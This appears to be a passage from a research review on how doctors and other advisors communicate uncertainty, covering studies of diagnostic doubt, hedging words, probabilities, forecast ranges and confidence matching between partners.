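In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018) compared three ways of expressing the same uncertainty. In their study, 71 parents read about a consultation for three weeks of abdominal pain. The doctor either said outright that the cause was unclear, named the most likely cause, or listed several possible diseases. Parents who read the outright admission trusted the doctor less, thought the doctor less competent and were less inclined to follow the advice.

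A doctor who lists three possible diseases doesn't know which one the patient has, but the list shows that the doctor knows what could cause the pain. It also attributes the uncertainty to the illness rather than to the doctor. Hardeep Singh, who led the research, told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that word choice really matters.

The study had only about 24 parents per version. If the true effect were as large as the gap Johnson and colleagues found between the doctor who expressed no doubt and the one who left his doubt unresolved, a comparison of two groups of 24 would detect it only about one time in three. Small studies that do find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

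*Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies, including one by Ogden and colleagues (2002) that covered a wider range of phrases and behaviors. In that study, 66 doctors and 550 patients at six English practices rated how each one would affect patients' confidence in the doctor. Another review, *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, lists the items, including "I do not know", "I have not come across this before", using a book or computer, and asking a nurse for advice.

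Patients thought that a doctor looking something up was harmless or even helpful, but that a doctor asking a nurse would damage their confidence in the doctor. They also thought that spoken admissions of doubt would do more damage than the doctors expected. They disliked phrases such as "Let's see what happens." That may describe a sensible plan, since many symptoms go away by themselves, but it doesn't tell patients what to watch for or when to come back. However, patients were predicting their reactions, and people may react differently when their own doctor says such things.

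A more recent experiment found little harm from openness about uncertainty. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025), 111 members of the British public watched two videos of a doctor explaining either a headache or a change in bowel habit. In one video, the doctor expressed doubt openly and through words such as "likely", and discussed other possible diagnoses. In the other, the doctor acknowledged no uncertainty. About 64% preferred the video with more uncertainty.

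That video made participants more worried, by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It did not reliably change their satisfaction, their trust in the doctor or how competent they thought the doctor was. A serious loss of trust is unlikely, since the 99% confidence interval for the change in trust ran from a fall of 0.30 points to a rise of 0.65.

These participants may have reacted differently from the parents because the uncertain doctor also gave them more information. Those who preferred that doctor most often said that they wanted to be better informed. Participants could also compare the two videos directly, as Price and Stone's students could compare the two financial advisors, whereas a real patient hears only one explanation. They were also unusually well educated, with about three quarters holding a degree, although education did not predict which video they preferred.

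Numeric probabilities are largely missing from this research. The closest phrase to one in Dahm and colleagues' table of 19 studies is "there's a good chance that", so these studies give little guidance on how patients would respond to "70% likely".

There is also little direct evidence about doctors who combine doubt with a plan. Dahm and colleagues cite a case study of one boy with breathing problems, whose parents felt reassured when the doctor was open about the uncertainty and involved them in planning. They also cite interviews in which 18 pediatric clinicians linked honesty and planning with trust, but these were the clinicians' impressions of their patients. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, most participants said they would be very likely to return if their symptoms persisted, whichever video they had seen. This suggests that expressing doubt does a doctor little harm when patients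 know what to do next.

*Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty* (2023) describes an attempt to help doctors explain uncertainty to patients. The researchers asked primary care doctors to talk through four invented cases, such as a new headache, as they would with a patient. Singh called the work a great start but pointed out that many of the patients who contributed were spokespeople for advocacy groups and may not be typical.

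### Scenarios and real visits

Researchers who study real consultations usually find less harm from admitted uncertainty than those who use scenarios. For *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, Gordon and colleagues (2000) recorded 216 patients' visits to 43 doctors at a general medicine clinic. The doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of the visits, and patients were more satisfied when doctors expressed it more often.

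Patients were more satisfied with doctors who expressed more uncertainty, but the uncertainty itself may not have pleased them. These doctors also said more positive things, gave more information and did more to involve patients in decisions. After the researchers adjusted for these habits, uncertainty was no longer independently associated with satisfaction. This adjustment is hard to interpret, though. If admitting doubt leads a doctor to explain more, the explanation is part of how the admission affects the patient, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

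The patients who heard the most uncertainty were also better educated, wanted more information and asked more questions, so doctors may mostly have been open with people who welcomed it. The patients were seeing doctors they already knew, and in Ogden and colleagues' study, patients with more experience of their doctor tolerated uncertainty better. Patients who have seen a doctor get things right for ten years can weigh that record against one "I don't know", but people reading a scenario have no such record to consider.

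Another reason is that patients tend to rate their own doctors very highly. *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* (2022) reports that between 81% and 86% of patients gave their doctor a top overall rating, which makes a small effect hard to detect. Doctors who said they tolerated uncertainty well got slightly more top ratings than doctors with medium or low tolerance, but doctors who tolerate uncertainty well may not tell patients when they are unsure.

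Dahm and colleagues also describe a study by Epstein and colleagues (2007), who recorded 100 American doctors with actors playing patients and surveyed 4,746 real patients. The real patients did not give lower ratings for trust, knowledge or satisfaction to doctors who said "I don't know" to the actors. This design avoids one problem with the clinic study, because the doctors couldn't admit uncertainty only to patients who would welcome it. However, the patients who gave the ratings hadn't heard the recorded admissions, so the study shows how patients regard doctors who tend to admit uncertainty, not how they react when it happens.

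In *Is it good to express uncertainty to a patient?*, Blanch, Hall and colleagues (2009) counted expressions of uncertainty in 147 videos of third-year medical students examining actors. They showed some of the videos to 244 people, who rated the students from the patient's point of view. The more often students expressed uncertainty, the less satisfied the viewers were and the less they liked the student. The researchers did not control how much uncertainty each student expressed, so weaker students may have expressed more of it and also done a worse job. The viewers also had no relationship with the students, and patients may worry more when a student sounds unsure than when an experienced doctor does.

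The link was stronger for male students than for female ones. By contrast, a Swiss study by Cousin and colleagues (2013), also in Dahm and colleagues' review, linked uncertainty to lower satisfaction only when a female doctor expressed it to a male patient. The researchers surveyed 120 people about scenarios and 69 patients after real visits, and dividing either sample by the sex of both doctor and patient leaves small groups. Neither result is a good basis for advising male and female doctors to talk to patients differently.

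### Satisfaction, competence, trust and following advice

A patient can like a doctor and doubt their skill, or be annoyed with a doctor and still take the pills. The studies that measured these reactions separately found the following when a doctor admitted uncertainty:

| Study | Method | Satisfaction | Perceived competence | Trust | Following advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhise and colleagues | Written scenario | Lower | Lower | Lower | Less inclined |
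| Cox and colleagues | Two videos | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change in plans to return |
| Gordon and colleagues | Patients' own visits | Higher, but not independently | – | – | – |
| Epstein and colleagues | Patient survey | Not lower | Not lower | Not lower | – |

Where patients' reactions changed, they changed together, so there is no sign that patients admire an uncertain doctor's honesty while doubting the doctor's skill. Worry is the exception, since Cox and colleagues' participants became more worried but did not trust the doctor less. Some said they would rather be fully informed even if it frightened them.

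Following advice is the outcome closest to the weight of advice, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Participants reported what they would do in an imaginary situation, and none of these studies checked whether anyone took the medicine or came back. Cost, distance and fear keep some real patients away, whatever they said on a questionnaire. People's ratings of an advisor can also differ from their behavior, as they did in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing studies, so a patient who rates an unsure doctor lower may follow the advice just as closely.

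### The case for telling patients

Johnson and colleagues found that patients were less satisfied when doctors admitted uncertainty, but still concluded that doctors must admit it. They argue that patients have a right to know because informed consent depends on it. Knowing lets patients share in the decision and form realistic expectations, and disclosure gives the doctor some legal protection if things go badly. The researchers also suggest that a calm and reassuring manner may prevent much of the dissatisfaction, although they didn't test this.

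The main argument against admitting uncertainty is that it can harm patients. Doctors in many countries may withhold information if they reasonably believe it would seriously harm the patient, a principle known as therapeutic privilege. This principle is hard to invoke for ordinary diagnostic doubts, because in Cox and colleagues' study worry rose by only about one point out of ten and most participants preferred to know. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, tells them to explain any uncertainty about a diagnosis.

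About a third of the participants preferred less uncertainty, however, and doctors can't easily identify them. Cox and colleagues found no link between people's preferences and their education or their general dislike of uncertainty. They warn that guessing preferences from a patient's background could worsen inequality, since studies have found that doctors already give black patients less information than white patients. Asking patients what they want to know helps only partly, because someone who doesn't realize that a normal brain scan can miss a bleed won't think to ask about it.

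Cox and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors lean toward disclosure unless the patient has made clear that they don't want it, because this suits most people. This recommendation is based on how many patients prefer openness and doesn't account for how strongly they feel. If hearing about cancer harmed the minority far more than openness helped the majority, the best policy could be different. The small average rise in worry makes this unlikely, but a few patients could have been very frightened without raising the average much.

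Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave 36 hospital doctors the same written cases and found that they differed markedly in how much doubt they conveyed. *Managing diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* cites a survey in which doctors who expected more patients to react badly to ambiguous information were more likely to decide for the patient. If these doctors never admit doubt, they cannot find out whether their patients would have coped with it.

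The strongest practical argument for disclosing uncertainty is that when a confident diagnosis is wrong, a patient who believes the matter is settled has less reason to come back if symptoms persist. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, a 2021 review, describes a study of patients with late cancer diagnoses, whose doctors had often given them a working diagnosis of a harmless condition without discussing the alternatives. But the study included only patients whose cancer was found late. Many patients whose first diagnosis was correct may have heard an equally confident explanation, and without a comparison group the study can't show whether openness would have led to earlier treatment.

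The experiments on patients' reactions miss this harm because participants give their ratings immediately. If a doctor tells 100 people that their headache is nothing serious and is wrong about two of them, all 100 may leave satisfied. Patients may turn against the confident doctor only when they learn of the misdiagnosis, as Sah and colleagues' participants did when they could see the advisor's errors. An experiment could test this by adding a second scene to Cox and colleagues' videos, in which the patient returns with the serious illness that only one of the doctors had mentioned.

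### Doctors who consult a computer

A doctor can also reveal uncertainty by asking for help. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, studied reactions to doctors who use diagnostic software. In two experiments, students imagined they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in the leg, and read about a doctor who used no aid, an unspecified aid, or one developed at a prestigious medical center. A third experiment repeated the ankle scenario with 74 patients in a clinic waiting room.

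In a fourth experiment, 131 medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed the aid's recommendation, or overruled it in favor of more or less aggressive treatment. In all four experiments, participants rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability, even when the aid had prestigious makers or the participants were medical students.

In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether patients object to the computer or to a doctor who needs help from anyone. Participants rated a doctor who made the diagnosis unaided above one who used a computer aid, but not above one who consulted an expert colleague. This suggests that they objected to the computer. Ogden and colleagues' patients, however, accepted a doctor who used a computer and objected to one who asked a nurse.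 Those patients may have cared whether the source seemed to know more than the doctor.

Johnson and colleagues' viewers were also more satisfied with a doctor who checked a computer than with one who checked a textbook. Both doctors had already admitted that they were unsure, so the computer settled a doubt that viewers knew about, whereas in Arkes and colleagues' scenarios, using the aid may have been the first sign that the doctor needed help. Among Johnson and colleagues' viewers, those who most strongly believed that a doctor should know every answer were more satisfied than others with the doctor who used a computer, and less satisfied with the one who used a textbook.

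Newer research on AI is broadly consistent with Arkes and colleagues' findings. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Participants rated the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic if the advertisement mentioned AI, even when the doctor used it only for administrative work. Using AI for paperwork doesn't show whether a doctor can diagnose an illness unaided, so the lower ratings can't come only from the belief that capable doctors don't need help.

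## Hedging words, numeric probabilities and ranges

The doctors in these studies almost always expressed doubt in words. Advisors can also express it as a probability, such as 70%, or as a range. Listeners don't react to all of these forms in the same way, and some forms don't seem to hurt the advisor's standing.

### What "likely" leaves open

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds they meant, Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant. He recalled in a 1964 essay that their odds in favor of an attack ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, so they had disagreed even on whether an attack was more likely than not.

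In the 1980s, the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten found a similar problem with everyday phrases. When they asked people to rank expressions of probability, each person gave much the same order on different occasions, but the order varied from person to person. Their own consistency may be why people seldom notice that others use these words differently.

How a judge interprets a hedging word can change a decision. Suppose a judge choosing between A and B is 60% sure of A, and an independent, well-calibrated advisor says the answer is "probably" B. If the judge takes "probably" to mean 55%, B is about 45% likely and the judge should stay with A. If the judge takes it to mean 85%, B is about 79% likely and the judge should switch.

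Hedging words also make it harder to hold an advisor to account. A listener can't work out the calibration of someone who only ever says "likely", and an advisor who turns out to be wrong can claim to have meant 55%.

In 1990, Ido Erev and Brent Cohen described a "preference paradox" in which people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them as words. Both preferences are reasonable, because a listener choosing between two treatments or two stocks needs something to compare, while a speaker often has only a rough feeling and doesn't want others to treat it as a measurement.

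### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

An advisor who gives a number must also choose what it describes. "I am 70% sure" describes the advisor's state of mind, while "there is a 70% chance" describes the event. Researchers make a related distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when someone doesn't know what year the Suez Canal opened. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as with a coin toss, and nobody can remove it by looking something up.

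Ülkümen, Fox and Malle found in 2016 that people choose words like "sure" and "confident" when uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and words like "chance" and "probability" when it comes from luck. Woo tested whether listeners also prefer advisors whose words fit the kind of uncertainty, since the right words could show that the advisor understands the problem.

In Woo's first experiment, 60 people either judged whether historical events happened before or after a given year, or predicted whether a city's temperature on a future date would be above or below a given value. Each person had two advisors who were about equally accurate. One said things like "I am 80% confident that", and the other said things like "There is an 80% chance that".

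The wording made no detectable difference. Participants' average competence ratings for the two advisors were between 4.4 and 4.7 out of 7 in both tasks. Woo measured influence by comparing how participants' confidence changed when the advisor agreed with them and when the advisor disagreed. The gap was about 28 points for both advisors in the history task and 12 to 13 points for both in the temperature task, so both had less influence in the temperature task.

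Many participants may not have noticed the wording. When Woo asked them to match six phrases to the two advisors, they got 3.2 right on average, about what guessing would produce. Woo ran four more experiments, two with the same tasks and two with new ones, including the stock market and a coin toss. Only one of the four reliably supported the prediction, and Woo could not replicate that result.

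Wording may matter more for the advisor, since Van Zant's advisors did not reliably exaggerate when they described the event instead of their own ability. Woo's results suggest that advisors who describe the event won't lose influence.

### An unsure advisor and uncertain advice

When an advisor says "I think it's B, but I'm not sure", the advisor may know too little, or the question may be one that nobody can answer with certainty. Researchers have to vary these two sources of uncertainty separately to find out which one listeners dislike.

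In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested how people respond to uncertain advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of upcoming basketball or baseball games after reading advice that the researchers had taken from well-calibrated betting markets. Each piece of advice supposedly came from a different person, so participants couldn't learn any advisor's track record.

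The researchers varied how sure the advisor sounded by adding or leaving out the words "I am not sure but". They separately varied how certain the advice was:

| | Certain advice | Uncertain advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident advisor | "The Chicago Cubs will win the game" | "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" |
| Unsure advisor | The same, after "I am not sure but" | The same, after "I am not sure but" |

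Other versions of the uncertain advice gave an approximate chance, called one team "more likely" to win, or gave a range for the number of points. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

Participants gave clearly lower ratings to advisors who said they weren't sure, as earlier research would predict, but they did not rate uncertain advice lower than certain advice. Passages from the paper quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice, but they do dislike advisors who are uncertain* (2022), a post on the economist's blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, describe the effects of specific wordings. Participants rated both "a 57% chance" and "about a 57% chance" higher than a flat prediction, and "I am X% confident that" the same as a flat prediction. In one study, advisors who said they were "very confident"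 got higher ratings than those who did not.

The exception was "probably", as participants rated advisors who said a team "will probably win" lower than those who said it would win. Vagueness alone can't explain this, because "more likely" is also vague and participants didn't mind it. Perhaps "probably" sounds like a mild "I'm not sure" from the advisor, while "more likely" compares the two teams. The parents in Bhise and colleagues' study may have made a similar distinction when they objected more to a doctor who admitted not knowing the cause of the pain than to one who listed possible causes.

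In two further studies, people chose between advisors. When one advisor gave a flat prediction and the other an approximate chance, 82.4% of people chose the advisor who gave the chance if that advisor came second, and 83.8% did if that advisor came first.

Preferring the forecast with a probability made sense. If a team has a 57% chance of winning, an advisor who says it will win has an expected Brier score of 0.43 (lower is better), if the listener takes that to mean 100%. An advisor who says 57% has an expected score of 0.25. Baseball fans know that even the best team loses many games, so they may conclude that an advisor who never allows for this is careless or exaggerating.

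The 2018 studies provide less evidence about how closely people follow such advice. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics, participants' predictions followed uncertain advice no less than certain advice. But participants made their predictions only after reading the advice, so the researchers couldn't calculate how much it had changed those predictions.

### Adding a range to a best guess

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured advice-taking directly. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, participants made their own forecast and then saw another one. Half of them, or two thirds in the last study, also saw a range around it. For a football game, everyone might see the same best guess of 45 total points, while some also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

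In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the other one, and earned more if their choice was accurate. In two studies they could revise their forecast instead, which makes it possible to calculate a weight of advice.

| Study | What people forecast | Source of the advice | Followed without a range | Followed with a range | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
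| 1 | Basketball points | Model | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| 2 | Basketball points | Model | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| 3 | Basketball points (one choice for all games) | Model | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| 4 | Baseball hits | Model | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| 5 | Baseball hits | Model | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| 6 | Baseball hits | Human | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| 7 | Baseball hits | Model | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
| 8 | Football points | Model | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
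| 9 | Football points | Model | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| 10 | Football points | Model | weight of 0.30 | weight of 0.32 | No |
| 11 | COVID-19 deaths | Model | weight of 0.48 | weight of 0.52 | Yes |
| 12 | Other people's preferences | Human | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% range), 40.8% (95% range) | Yes |

People followed the advice more often with a range in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was reliable in seven. If ranges made no difference, the chance of at least 11 studies showing this pattern would be about 1 in 300. But the effect is small, at about three percentage points in the sports studies. Stated confidence had a much larger effect than this on Sah and colleagues' participants when they had no feedback. In the range studies, most participants kept their own forecasts with or without a range, although the model's were more accurate wherever the researchers had designed them to be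 good.

In three of the studies, some participants first saw how the advisor's forecasts for recent games had turned out, but this did not change the effect of the range. It also didn't matter whether the advice was good or random. However, participants never received feedback on the forecasts they had followed or rejected, so none of them trusted a range and then saw the result fall outside it.

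### How a range persuades

A range may make the advice itself more credible. In the twelfth study, participants estimated how many of 100 people preferred, for example, politics to sports. Before choosing a forecast, they rated the accuracy of the advisor's answer and their own from 1 to 9. They rated the advisor's answer 5.37 without a range, 5.67 with a 75% range and 5.77 with a 95% range. They rated their own answers about the same in all three groups. The researchers didn't manipulate these beliefs, but the ratings fit the idea that people think more highly of an advisor who allows for uncertainty.

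A range can also show people that their own estimate is far off. Participants made their estimates before seeing the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons could group them by whether their estimates fell inside or outside the range, even if they never saw it. In the fifth study, showing the range raised the share who followed the model from 69.8% to 81.2% among participants whose estimates fell outside it, but made no difference among those whose estimates fell inside. The effect was reliable for estimates outside the range in eight of the eleven studies that allowed this comparison.

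Showing a range sometimes reduced the weight people gave to advice when their own estimates were already inside it. Participants in the COVID-19 study forecast the American death toll for August 1, 2020, about three weeks ahead. Those whose estimates were inside the range gave the model a weight of 0.43 if they couldn't see the range and 0.37 if they could. Those whose estimates were outside gave it 0.49 if they couldn't see the range and 0.56 if they could. A range can therefore reassure people that their own answer is good enough. It raised the average weight in this study because about three quarters of the estimates fell outside it.

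The researchers report that people followed the advisor equally often with a 75% range and with a wider 95% range. But both ranges expressed the same uncertainty, a typical error of about five people. For a best guess of 56, the 75% range was 50 to 62 and the 95% range was 46 to 66, which is wider only because it has to be more likely to include the answer. This comparison therefore can't show whether people would prefer an advisor who claimed to be more precise, as the buyers in Moore's advice market did.

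In the twelfth study, the 95% ranges made advice more persuasive even though they were overconfident. The advisor's best guess was either correct or off by five or eleven in either direction. The range extended seven to ten from the best guess, so it missed the true answer whenever the guess was off by eleven. If the five versions came up equally often, the range contained the true answer only 60% of the time. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't discover this.

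### Ranges from people and from models

Participants believed the forecasts came from a statistical model in ten of the studies and from a person in the other two. The range helped in both cases. It raised the share who followed the human advisors by 4.3 percentage points in the sixth study and about 6 in the twelfth. In the eight studies where people chose between their own forecast and a model's, it raised the share who chose the model's by about 3 points on average, with results from a 1-point drop to a 7-point rise.

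These figures may not show that people reward a human more than a model for admitting uncertainty, because the quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference between the fifth and sixth studies. Those two are the closest match, since both used baseball hits and a 90% range that extended nine hits either way, but the model's advice in the fifth was good and the human's in the sixth was random. Random advice is often far from a sensible estimate, so 25% of participants' estimates fell outside the range in the sixth study, compared with 7% in the fifth. Among estimates outside the range, the range raised advice-following by 13 points for the human and 11 for the model.

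No study randomly assigned participants to receive the same forecasts from either a person or a model, so the results can't rule out a small difference between the two. But ranges also increased people's confidence in a model's forecasts, which suggests that they persuade partly for reasons other than making a person seem honest or modest. The models gave only a number and a range, which is much simpler than a chatbot's hedged sentences.

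### When admitting uncertainty costs more

Most participants in these studies were sports fans predicting games, and fans know that the better team can lose. Nobody could expect an exact answer on the other topics either, which were a pandemic's death toll and strangers' preferences. People may find an advisor realistic for being 57% sure about a baseball game, but think an advisor who is 57% sure what year the Suez Canal opened hasn't looked it up.

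Lohre (2020) suggests on a conference poster that how much admitting uncertainty hurts a speaker may depend on whether people attribute it to the speaker's lack of knowledge or to chance. In a talk, Rude (2023) asks whether the kind of uncertainty people perceive could explain why some findings show that ranges help experts and others show that over-precise predictions do. Woo also notes that studies that found a preference for uncertain advice generally used tasks with unpredictable outcomes, while much research on advice uses questions with a definite answer.

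Evidence about published statistics partly supports this. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that people became less confident in a number when it came with numeric uncertainty, but did not lose trust in its source. In Gaertig and Simmons's twelfth study, by contrast, a range made the advice seem more accurate. This may be because people expect statistics about the present to be more exact than forecasts. In any case, it is reasonable to be less confident in a number that is uncertain.

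The width of a range can matter too. Woo describes a 2024 study by Du and colleagues in which people preferred advisors who gave small ranges over those who gave exact figures, but used the advice less when it was extremely uncertain. This fits Yaniv and Foster's finding that people rate an estimate lower when its range is too wide. A range of 197 to 217 points for a basketball game, for example, is still useful to a fan.

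Low probabilities also make a different impression from ranges. Giving a team a 30% chance of winning expresses the same confidence as giving its opponent a 70% chance. But according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015), people thought a forecaster who gave the higher number was more confident, more trustworthy and more thorough. They mistook low confidence in one team for low confidence in the forecast. An advisor can avoid this problem by giving the probability of the more likely outcome. Participants in the 2018 laboratory study also preferred uncertain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher.

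Price and Stone's model, in which 5% and 95% seem equally confident, doesn't predict this mistake. People may see the two as equally confident when they look over a long list of stocks, but not when they judge a single forecast about a named team.

Telling people that the evidence is uncertain also seems to reduce their trust. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people in Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first, everyone read that about 8 out of 100 people who tested positive would die, and some also read that the quality of the evidence for this figure was uncertain. Later experiments compared describing the evidence as high quality, low quality or of unknown quality with not describing its quality.

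People trusted the figure less, and used it less in their decisions, when they read that the evidence was poor. They reacted in much the same way when they read that the quality of the evidence was unknown. Giving a reason, such as disagreement between experts, made no difference. Calling the evidence good did not reliably raise trust compared with not describing the evidence at all.

This asymmetry resembles the presumption of calibration. People who read nothing about the quality of the evidence seem to have assumed it was good, so they learned little from a favorable label and much more from an unfavorable one. The asymmetry also resembles the reaction to an advisor who says "I am not sure but", which likewise expresses doubt about the basis of the claim. People who were warned about the evidence had to guess how far off the figure might be, whereas a range would have given them an estimate.

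### Why people can prefer both extreme and uncertain advice

Students in Price and Stone's study tended to prefer an overconfident financial advisor to a moderate one. Most participants in the 2018 choice studies preferred an advisor who gave a probability to one who made a flat prediction. These results seem to conflict. The idea that people accept uncertainty about chance events can't explain the difference, because stock prices are at least as unpredictable as baseball games.

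However, Price and Stone compared two advisors who both gave probabilities, one more extreme than the other, whereas the 2018 studies compared an advisor who gave a probability with one who gave none. Suppose a team has a 57% chance of winning. One advisor says 57%, another says 90%, and a third says the team will certainly win. Price and Stone's results suggest that many people would prefer the 90% advisor to the 57% advisor, and the later results suggest that most would prefer the 57% advisor to the certain one. Someone with both preferences could choose the 90% advisor, who sounds well informed but admits that the team might lose. An experiment offering all three advisors would show whether people do this.

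*Sex, Drugs and Economics* raises the question of whether people would prefer 95% certain advice to 100% certain advice, and suggests that claims of complete certainty may lack credibility. If so, the most persuasive probability to give for an uncertain event may be high but below 100%.

Gaertig and Simmons concluded in 2018 that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, since people don't judge them more harshly for realistic uncertainty. Their results support this for advisors tempted to present a 57% chance as a certainty, but they don't cover advisors who might call it 80%. Those advisors would still be admitting uncertainty, and people might rate them higher for giving the higher number. Similarly, advisors who give ranges could make them too narrow. Competition could therefore still push advisors toward overconfidence even if they all stated probabilities.

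### Reflective listeners and varied confidence

Some listeners distrust very high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (*Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, September 2025) measured how reflective people were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. The best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

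People who did poorly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, as the confidence heuristic predicts. People who did well saw moderately confident advisors as more expert, and tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence unless the situation allowed for such confidence. The same pattern appeared when people judged a single forecaster and when they chose between two.

This could weaken the case for a single most persuasive level of confidence, because a claim of 95% could persuade one listener and put off another. It might also help explain why experiments on similar topics reach different results, if their participants differ in how reflective they are. Gaertig and Simmons recruited online participants, while Price and Stone's were college students, but neither group's scores on such a test are available to check this explanation.

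Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors who make several predictions seem more expert if their confidence varies, and that this can be true even when their average confidence is lower. For example, one forecaster might say 80% for each of ten games, while another says 95% for three games and 60% for seven. The second averages about 70%, but appears to know which games are hard to predict.

Looking for varied confidence makes sense, because an advisor who always gives the same figure, as Ruth did, has no resolution. But variation doesn't guarantee resolution. A forecaster who picked three games at random to call 95% would sound just as discerning, and only the results would show whether teams favored at 95% won more often than teams favored at 60%.

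## How well people learn what an advisor's confidence is worth

People need to see many results before they can judge what an advisor's confidence is worth. If a forecaster who is right about 70% of the time picks three games at random and says he is 95% sure of each, he will still get all three right about one time in three. A listener who saw only those three games would think the forecaster knew which games were safe. The advisors in Sah and colleagues' study were easier to judge because each was always right or always wrong. To study how people learn from more mixed records, psychologists have used quick visual tasks that people can repeat dozens or hundreds of times with the same partner or advisor.

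### Pairs who share their confidence

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested whether two people see better together than either does alone. Each pair saw two displays of striped patches, one after the other, each for less than a tenth of a second. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on one answer, and then learned whether it was right. In the first experiment, the 15 pairs noticed small differences in contrast more reliably together than their better member did alone.

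To explain the gain, the researchers modeled a pair who tell each other how sure they are on each trial and follow the surer person. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, this gives:

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two people with a sensitivity of 10 reach about 14 together. If one has 10 and the other 3, the pair reaches only about 9, so the better observer should work alone. This is true whenever the weaker member is less than about 41% as sensitive as the stronger. The weaker member will still sometimes feel sure by chance, and the pair gives that feeling as much weight as the better observer's. If the pair scaled each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity, it would reach 10.4 instead of 9 and would never do worse than its better member.

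In the second experiment, the researchers added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. Pairs did not reliably beat their better member, and most did worse than that member when the weaker one was less than about 40% as sensitive. This doesn't show that people can't learn what a partner's confidence is worth, because the noise changed from trial to trial and neither partner knew about it.

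Two further experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Fourteen pairs who saw each other's choices and learned the right answers, but could not talk, did no better than their better member. Another 11 pairs talked without ever learning the right answers, and they still did better than their better member. Sharing confidence on each question helped people in a way that a record of past results did not.

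*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) replicated the gain. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Koriat's work also showed that pairs keep relying on confidence when it is misleading, and then do worse than one person alone. Trick questions could have this effect, since someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may well be surer than a partner who half remembers that it is Canberra.

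### Partners who match each other's confidence

Following the surer person works only if both people use the confidence scale in the same way. The same article describes a study by Bang and colleagues (2017) in which pairs of people answered separately, then saw each other's answers and confidence before deciding together. Partners came to express certainty and doubt about as often as each other, which Bang and colleagues called confidence matching.

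Matching confidence levels helps partners who are equally skilled. Suppose Carla and Dev are both right 70% of the time, but Carla usually says she is 90% sure and Dev usually says he is 60% sure. If they always go with the more confident person's answer, Carla wins nearly every disagreement even though she is no more accurate. Once they use the confidence scale the same way, whoever has better evidence on a question is more likely to win.

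Matching each other's confidence hurts partners whose skills differ, because their stated confidence no longer shows who is the better judge. Suppose Carla is right on 80% of two-choice questions, Dev is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. Carla is then right in 73% of their disagreements. If matching leads each of them to win half of the disagreements, the pair is right 70% of the time, which is worse than Carla alone.

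People may match a partner's confidence because their own confidence has changed, or only to get along. The experiments in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* found signs of both. Without feedback, people matched their partner's stated confidence and also changed how much information they sought, which the researchers used as an indicator of private confidence. When people had feedback and had to follow a rule for joint decisions, they matched their partner's stated confidence but did not change how much information they sought.

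A partner's confidence can also raise a person's own confidence without improving their answers. In the two studies in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, people were more confident and answered faster with a highly confident partner than with a hesitant one, but they were no more accurate. This makes it harder to judge an advisor, because people who don't know the right answers have little to judge by except their own opinions and how sure they are of them.

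### Judging an advisor without knowing the answers

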